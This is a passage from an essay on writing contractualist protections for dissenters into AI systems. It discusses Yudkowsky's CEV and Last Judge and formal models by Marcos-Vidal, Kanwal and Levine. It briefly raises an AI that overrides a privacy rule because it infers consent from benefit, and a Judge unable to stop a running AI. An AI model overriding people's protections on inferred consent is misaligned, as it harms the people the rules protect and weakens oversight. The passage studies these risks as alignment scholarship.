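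On Frick's view, a designer who wanted the method approved would therefore do better not to look at the wiring records. Frick discusses a similar case in which doctors could identify the doomed children only with a very expensive test. He thinks they may give the vaccine without testing, because there are justifiable limits to what anyone must spend to learn more about a particular child. This is reasonable when a test is expensive, but it doesn't excuse a designer whose system already holds the records and could search them in seconds.

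One might try to settle the matter by asking whether people could reject a principle that permits designers not to look. This is an inference from Frick's view, but the answer seems to depend on how the information could be used. If the system could use it to warn the 80,000 and repair their wiring, everyone would have a reason to want the search, as long as it burdened each person by less than the 0.0001 units it would save them. If the information could only stop the project, then before anyone looked, every person would have better prospects if the designer stayed ignorant. In that case, Frick's measure seems to permit choosing not to find out, and the 80,000 have no complaint strong enough to prevent it.

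Steuwer's view avoids this result because he measures complaints by the facts that determine what happens to each person, not by what the designer has discovered. He gives the example of a doctor who has to give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, and the doctor doesn't know who has which. She knows that whatever she does will help one and harm the other, and she would be deceiving herself if she ignored this and said there was no conflict between them because each has the same fifty-fifty prospects. This is still true if she has lost the patients' names or never asked for them.

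That protects people whose wiring or genes already settle that they will die, but not the luckless. Steuwer counts a coin toss as random because nobody can choose its exact force. If better systems could measure and control such details, some victims who now count as luckless might come to count as doomed. Software also rarely uses true randomness. Steuwer says that a lottery based on unknown birthdays only hides a result that the facts have already settled, and the same seems true of a program that draws victims with a number generator whose starting value is already fixed.

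Frick's requirement that every act be justifiable at the time could help as well. If a surge strikes a home without warning, the designer has no later chance to reconsider. But if the system has to cut off power to some homes in a shortage and chooses them at random, it has a list of addresses before it cuts anyone off. The people on the list now face the full harm, and the designer would have to justify the cutoff to each of them. This is again an inference, but it suggests that an automated system that selects people at random often has a record of its victims before they are harmed.

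Prediction does not always favour dissenters. Ruth lost on the bilateral test to the 1,000 heart patients whom monitoring would save, but that result depends on counting the patients' complaints in full although nobody knows who they are. On Steuwer's view, their complaints count in full because they are already ill. On Frick's view, each of 8 billion people has a one in eight million chance of being a patient, so the strongest complaint in favour of monitoring is 0.000125 units, and Ruth wins easily. Monitoring is the only way to learn who the patients are, so on Frick's view their complaints cannot become strong enough to justify it until it has already begun.

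## Writing the restriction into an AI system

A designer who accepted the individualist restriction would still have to ask whether she was entitled to impose it on billions of people. She would also need a version precise enough for a machine to compute, and good information about what each person stood to lose.

### The case against a bill of rights

Yudkowsky thought programmers were not entitled to write this restriction into an AI. His correspondent Christian Rovner worried that CEV might let a majority do as it liked with everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner believed some things were wrong whatever anyone thought of them, and that an AI could learn what those things were only by asking people like Rovner. If most extrapolated people disagreed with Rovner, they might win. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, though that was the obvious remedy.

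Yudkowsky said that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be mistaken. Scanlon's change of mind supports him. A programmer who had permanently built the bilateral test into an AI in 1998 would have committed the world to a rule that Scanlon rejected 27 years later, and the AI would still have no reason to save five swimmers rather than one. This is a reason not to make a restriction permanent, but a designer can adopt a rule and leave room to revise it.

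Yudkowsky also thought that writing rights into an AI would amount to taking over the world, however good the programmers' intentions. He tested this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were able to build a superintelligence, convinced that they were the good side, and afraid of making a mistake. He asked what advice he would give them and resolved to follow it himself. He would not want them to write in their own principles, so he should not write in his. He thought they would advise him to extrapolate the volition of all humanity, since they could not expect him to extrapolate only that of Muslims.

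Yudkowsky's test, which imagines al-Qaeda programmers building the AI, is a good one, but the individualist restriction does better on it than a list of favourite principles. Yudkowsky notes that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, which worries the imaginary programmers. They and Yudkowsky would each have a strong reason to want the other to protect people whom the majority outvotes. Both could accept a rule against sacrificing a few people for small gains to many, without knowing whose values would prevail. But they would disagree about who decides whether an objection is reasonable. If the al-Qaeda programmers decided, the restriction would do little for a woman who objected to obeying men. The test is therefore a stronger objection to a designer's power to interpret the restriction than to the restriction itself.

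### Which choices humanity could undo

Rovner replied that he wanted people to have power over themselves, not over others. Yudkowsky said that choosing this for humankind was also an imposition, and returned to his argument that people can move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. His concern was reversibility, so he would start with the individual procedure if only the move from individual to collective were possible.

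The argument assumes that a collective procedure would keep everyone in it long enough for them to change their minds. Yet he admitted that 80 percent of people might disenfranchise the other 20 percent, who could not then vote themselves back in. The majority could still relent, so the exclusion is not quite as final as rules that nobody can change, but this makes little difference to the people excluded. If the majority also made sure that they grew up selfish, as he feared, there might be nobody left who wanted the old procedure back.

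Yudkowsky wrote that initial dynamics "should not start out having already taken one-way steps." CEV meets this condition because it permits such a step but does not begin by taking one. Someone who cares about reversibility also has reason to guard against permitting it. For example, the initial dynamic could be free to rewrite itself in any way except one that stops counting somebody's volition. This rule would protect humanity's ability to change course, which Yudkowsky appeals to, without specifying which laws are good.

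He could reply that the rule still makes programmers decide who counts, when he wanted extrapolated humanity to settle questions such as whether chimpanzees should become citizens. But a rule that only forbids removing people would leave that question open. Its real weakness is that it protects so little. Ruth would keep her vote, but monitoring would still benefit 999 people for every one who objects.

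The individualist restriction would protect a dissenter better. It judges rules that everybody shares, unlike the individual procedure that Yudkowsky rejected, which gives each person a separate domain with fixed rules between them. The restriction would, however, be hard to remove. If it also governed changes to itself, people could abandon it only if nobody could reasonably reject abandoning it, and those who object to monitoring plainly could. Yudkowsky took compromise out of the first procedure to avoid this kind of inertia. A dissenter wants the inertia, because a protection that the majority can remove whenever it becomes inconvenient would do little for her. But a mistaken version of the restriction would also be hard to remove.

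Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound every later system. But extrapolated humanity would have to choose it, so a minority would get these rights only if enough other people wanted it to have them.

### An off switch but no steering wheel

In the meantime, Yudkowsky relied on the Last Judge. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the AI's predicted outcome before it acted. The Judge could only approve the outcome or stop it. The programmers could also refuse to go on, but nobody could adjust the result.

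If the Judge said no, the programmers could try something else, such as extrapolating an idealized person with a push towards altruism. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, and he thought that looking through many more would amount to picking the future they liked.

Yudkowsky kept the Judge's power small because he doubted that people could judge the future well. He imagined an American from 1800 looking at the year 2000. Even most abolitionists of the time, he thought, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was sure that something about our future would horrify us too, however well things went, so a Judge can't stop everything that looks horrifying.

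Scanlon's test might help the Judge here without being in the AI's code, because applying it requires identifying a particular person's reason. The visitor from 1800 would struggle to name a person whom interracial marriage gravely burdened, whereas anyone could have named the people slavery burdened. A Judge could search the predicted outcome for people who could complain of a grave burden.

Even a Judge who found a heavy burden on a few people might not stop the AI. The Judge can only approve or refuse the whole outcome, so if it included both monitoring and a cure for ageing, the Judge could not accept one and refuse the other. Refusing everything would also be dangerous. Yudkowsky says that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before, but he also thought that without a carefully designed AI, somebody's careless one would probably destroy everyone. A Judge who agreed with him would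 probably let the AI monitor 8 million unwilling people. The Judge could not stop the AI once it was running, so later objections would come too late. The Last Judge is therefore a better safeguard against a disaster for nearly everybody than against a heavy burden on a few.

### Is combining wills more neutral?

CEV may seem to leave the decision to humanity, but like a restriction, it depends on its designers' choices. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers decide whom to start from (people alive today, not animals or future generations), how far to extrapolate them, and in what order to ask the questions. He accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead humanity to different final procedures, each best by its own standards, and was content with that as long as the result was a good place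 to live.

Idealizing people's wishes takes judgement too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses economists and philosophers who try to correct people's preferences for ignorance, addiction or bias. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances distort a choice, and a ranking of preferences cannot settle either question. The paper makes this point about preferences in general, but it also applies to "knew more" and "grown up farther together". If a young woman from Ruth's community would want monitoring after ten years in a city, a programmer has to decide whether those years informed her or changed her into someone else.

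Ignorance of one's own position also does not settle how to combine people's interests. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, and reached different principles. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility. In the monitoring example, this chooser would accept monitoring, because a 99.9 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 100 give an expected gain of 0.899. A chooser who cared most about the worst position would refuse if the objectors ended up worst off. The designer still has to choose between these two rules.

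Neuman finds the same problem in the ordinary methods of training language models, which he says contain "an unavoidable political philosophy". A company has to choose whose judgements count as good examples and whether to follow average opinion, experts, or the interests of the most vulnerable. Popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just. But if a company trains a model to resist a popular prejudice, critics can complain that the model does not represent human values.

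Choosing a way of combining wills is therefore no more neutral than choosing a restriction. It may still be easier to explain, since most people understand counting everyone equally and could check whether the designer had done it. Whether the losers should accept the count is a separate question, and anyone who thinks the designer must justify the count to them already partly agrees with Scanlon.

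### Turning reasonable rejection into a formula

Developers already write principles into AI systems. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes Constitutional AI, a training method that starts from a written list of desired behaviours and ethical principles. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it against this list, and revises it. The developers train the model on the revised answers, then judge further answers by the same list and use those judgements to reward the model in another round of training.

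A designer could add a sentence to such a document forbidding the AI to justify a grave burden on one person by adding up small gains to many. The AI would still have to work out whom a rule affects, how badly, and what counts as small. Some researchers have tried to make contractualism precise enough to guide these judgments. However, Edelman and colleagues list contractualist models among approaches that are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

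*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) comes closest to Scanlon's 1998 method. It uses a formal system in which arguments attack and defeat one another. Each moral argument contains one reason, belonging to one person, and a number for how strongly the action promotes or violates something that person values. The argument with the larger number defeats the other, however many arguments are on each side.

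In their example, a household robot knows that one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette, and has to decide whether to tell the other. It works as follows:

1. Each person has a score for how much the information matters to their privacy and to their autonomy. A score below 2 is too low to support an argument.
2. The smoker owns the information and is not the one receiving it, which creates a privacy concern. With a privacy score of 3, this supports an argument against telling.
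3. The partner would receive the information and could make better decisions with it. With an autonomy score of 2, this supports an argument for telling.
4. The smoker has not consented, which would have cancelled the privacy argument.
5. Because 3 is greater than 2, the robot does not tell.

The rules also stop a person from objecting merely because an action harms somebody else. They therefore keep Scanlon's requirement that reasons be personal, as well as his requirement that each reason belong to a single person. In the monitoring example, if the 1 and the 100 were the scores, an objector would win no matter how many people benefited. Equal scores defeat each other and leave no conclusion, so the framework could not show that a lifeguard should save five swimmers rather than one. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have formalized both the part of the theory that Scanlon has given up and the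 parts he kept.

The minimum score does not fill the gap. Under Scanlon's relevance condition, whether a headache counts depends on what is at stake on the other side, but a fixed threshold of 2 admits or excludes it regardless. The threshold also makes a person's objection depend on their recorded attitude. Someone who has never thought about privacy might score 1 and so have no complaint, although Scanlon's generic reasons would give them one.

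Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, represent contractualism with a single formula. For each person *v*, they add up that person's welfare *U* over time, counting later welfare for less by a discount factor *γ*. The agent then chooses the action that makes the smallest of these totals as large as possible:

maximize min over *v* of Σ *γ*ᵗ *U*ᵥ(*t*)

They describe their mapping of ethical theories as deliberately schematic. The formula rules out adding up different people's gains, but it protects whoever is worst off, who may not be the person with the largest complaint, as Parfit's case of Jack showed. Suppose the worst-off person in the world has a total of 200 and would gain 1 from monitoring, while each objector would fall from 1,000 to 900. The minimum would rise from 200 to 201, so the formula would require monitoring. If the worst-off person gained nothing, the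 formula would rank monitoring and leaving things alone equally, even though the 8 million objectors would lose 100 each. In a world as unequal as ours, it would give most dissenters no protection.

Levine and colleagues depart furthest from the restriction. They treat a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join because each expects to be better off than under their best alternative. They define the ideal arrangement as the one that maximizes the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would have without cooperation. They note that the objective could instead be what nobody can reasonably reject, or total benefit.

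Whether the product protects an objector depends on the starting point. If the starting point is the present services without monitoring, objectors would lose by the change and would not join, so each of them has a veto. (The designer has to specify this veto separately, because the product of an even number of losses is positive.) But if the starting point is no services at all, and the services without monitoring are worth 500 units to everyone, monitoring would raise this to 501 for a beneficiary and lower it to 400 for an objector. Each beneficiary's gain then multiplies the product by 1.002 and each objector's loss multiplies it by 0.8, so 112 beneficiaries are enough to make up for one objector. Monitoring wins easily because there are 999 beneficiaries.

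The product protects people who would end up with almost nothing. If monitoring left each objector with fewer than about 68 of the original 500 units, the gains to the 999 beneficiaries could no longer make up for the loss. But this only limits how far adding up can go, without banning it.

| Proposal | What decides | Effect of numbers | Monitoring, with a loss of 100 against gains of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
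| Marcos-Vidal and colleagues | The strongest single reason | None | Forbidden |
| Kanwal and colleagues | The welfare of the worst-off person | None | Depends on how the worst-off person fares |
| Levine and colleagues | The product of everyone's gains | More beneficiaries strengthen the case | Any objector can block it, or it wins, depending on the starting point |

### What the experiments tested

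Of these proposals, only the one by Levine and colleagues includes an experiment. They argue that an AI can rarely work out an ideal agreement, so it should choose among easier approximations, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, according to the stakes and the effort required. They wrote 130 cases to develop their prompts, then tested four models on another 240 that an AI agent might face. Following the usual rule was right in half of these, while in the rest the right answer was to break it because everyone would benefit, including the person it protected. One example was whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague couldn't be reached.

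When the researchers told the models to follow rules, the models did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. When told to choose a method first, they were highly accurate on the easy cases with shorter answers and usually simulated a negotiation on the hard ones, and the smallest model gained the most.

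These results suggest that current models can reason about what people would agree to when prompted to do so. They provide little evidence about the restriction, because nobody in the hard cases had a serious reason to object. The researchers also wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the outcome of an ideal negotiation, so models that simulated a negotiation were likely to score well.

The cases should also make a dissenter a little nervous. In each hard case, the AI overrides a rule that protects somebody because it judges that the person would agree. When the judgement is right, everyone is better off. But monitoring also breaks a rule that protects privacy, and a system that had learned to infer consent from benefit might infer that Ruth consents to monitoring because it could catch her illnesses early. A better example from the research is a town with a noise rule where all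 the neighbours have actually agreed to a late party.

### Agreements among people with harmful values

Some contractualist proposals for AI do not rely on a formula. Levine and colleagues place their work alongside that of Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, whose 2025 paper treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, as *Position* summarizes them, reject the idea that AI should match people's preferences and propose standards negotiated by all relevant stakeholders. This approach is attractive because no party simply imposes its view on the rest.

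*Position* objects that a negotiation may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. It cites estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, and that about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A fair-minded negotiation among parents could easily produce a standard that permits physical punishment.

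The objection is strong against actual negotiations, and against simulated ones that copy people's present attitudes. It is weaker against Scanlon, because his test does not depend on what the parties would settle for. A child has a much graver complaint against beatings than a parent has against doing without them, even if every adult in the country approves. Bargaining also favours people who can walk away. If Ruth cannot live without the system's medicine, she gains a great deal from almost any agreement that includes it, so she cannot credibly hold out for privacy. In Scanlon's theory, her dependence does not weaken her objection.

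*Position* would put a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness beneath any agreement. It answers the possible objection that this floor reflects Western culture by saying that each item has an external benchmark. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for example, while what gender roles should be depends only on people's attitudes. By this standard, a ban on adding up complaints would not belong in the floor, because no measurement can show whether many small gains justify one grave loss. The paper treats the choice between individualism and collectivism as a legitimate difference to which an AI should adapt. If an AI also adapted to local views on the ban, dissenters would get the least protection where most people thought the few should give way to the many.

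### Who speaks for the objector

In the cigarette example, somebody had to give the smoker's privacy a score of 3. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign such weights or infer them from context, and that people would seldom state their own. The company that wanted to introduce monitoring might therefore set the weight given to the objectors' complaints.

Asking a sample of the public might miss a small dissenting minority. Citizens' assemblies, which Levine and colleagues count among the ways to reach real agreements, try to recruit a representative group. If one person in a thousand objects to monitoring, a random assembly of 100 people has about a 10 percent chance of including any objectors, and an assembly of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. On Scanlon's view, one person is enough to bring a reason forward, so a designer who followed him would look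 for the people with the most to lose rather than a cross-section.

Training can overlook objectors in a similar way. *Position* notes that the standard method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, largely treats disagreement as noise to average away. If one rater in a thousand finds an answer intolerable, the average hardly changes.

Levine and colleagues also suggest having several AIs debate, each representing a different stakeholder, with a human committee accepting or rejecting the outcome. This would at least give the objectors an advocate, but the advocate would only be as good as its model of them, and Neuman gives reasons to doubt that it would represent them well. Companies train models to sound calm, acknowledge every view and recommend compromise, and one moderate answer can hide that people hold incompatible positions. An AI that spoke for Ruth this way might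 offer a compromise in which the system watches her only on weekdays.

Limited computing power is a further difficulty. Kanwal and colleagues show that when an agent has a fixed amount of computation, the more people and relationships it distinguishes, the less far ahead it can trace consequences. In their simplest model, distinguishing twice as many roughly halves the distance. They assign contractualism to cases with few parties, where an agent can follow each objection a long way. A system that served billions would have to put people into groups.

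Their example of what grouping can do involves five users of a social network: two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Sanctioning only the extremists is best in the long run. If the planner groups the connector with the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, so it can no longer sanction only the extremists.

Grouping people could hide the objections to monitoring. If the system divides 8 billion people into 1,000 regions of 8 million, with 8,000 objectors in each, the average person in every region gains 0.899 units. A designer who applied the bilateral test to regions would then find no complaint against monitoring, because she had already added up the gains and losses within each region. The restriction works only if people are grouped by the burden they would bear, so that those who would lose 100 units form their own group.

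### Mistaken and exaggerated burdens

When the opposing gains are tiny, the bilateral test does not need an accurate figure for an objector's loss. But it is much more vulnerable than the total to a rare, large mistake, because a single person's complaint can decide the result. Suppose the system wrongly records one person in a million, or 8,000 people, as someone who will die without monitoring, at a loss of 1,000 units each. The gravest complaint against forbidding monitoring then rises from 1 to 1,000, more than any objector's 100, while the total gain changes by about 0.1 percent. The mistake would probably not change the result under Scanlon's revised view, since the objectors' losses seem relevant and there are 1,000 objectors for each false record. A designer who still used the bilateral test could ask for evidence about people in that position generally before letting individual records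 decide.

Some burdens may not appear in the figures. The framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues covers only the values its designers give it. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry about AIs that follow ten commandments. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so people would scream wherever the AI disregarded the ones its programmers had left out. If the designers' list contained privacy but not a shared religious life, the system would record the same loss for Ruth as for someone who dislikes cameras.

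People can also inflate their own complaints. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues concede that agents could manipulate their scores and so control which arguments win. The incentive is strong because a single successful exaggeration decides the case. If the scale stopped at 10, both sides would soon claim 10, and the framework would reach no conclusion. Exaggeration has much less effect if the designer uses the total. An objector who claimed to lose 1,000 units instead of 100 would reduce a net gain of 7.192 billion by 900, and all 8 million objectors would have to claim more than 999 each to reverse the result.

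CEV would be harder to manipulate by lying, since the AI would predict what people want from a model of their minds rather than from what they claim. Yudkowsky hoped his own choices would play some part in the extrapolation, but that he wouldn't understand their effect well enough to be tempted to manipulate it. That would protect the count from liars, but it would also keep honest objectors from knowing how the AI had counted them.

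Scanlon's theory offers a different answer to exaggeration. Because its reasons are generic, a designer could set one weight for losing a secluded way of life and apply it to everyone in that position. People would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the designer would again be the one deciding the weight, and may know little about seclusion and have an interest in the result.

A reasonable compromise would be for the designer to propose the weights and for objectors to contest them. *Position* suggests publishing its floor in numbered versions, with the reasoning, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. The weights a system gives to people's burdens could be published in the same way. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do not yet provide for such challenges, since their framework gives a single verdict without any exchange of reasons, though they want to extend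 it to a dialogue. Ruth could then find out that the system had scored her loss as 3 for privacy, and explain what it had missed. She would still need someone other than the system's owner to decide whether she was right.
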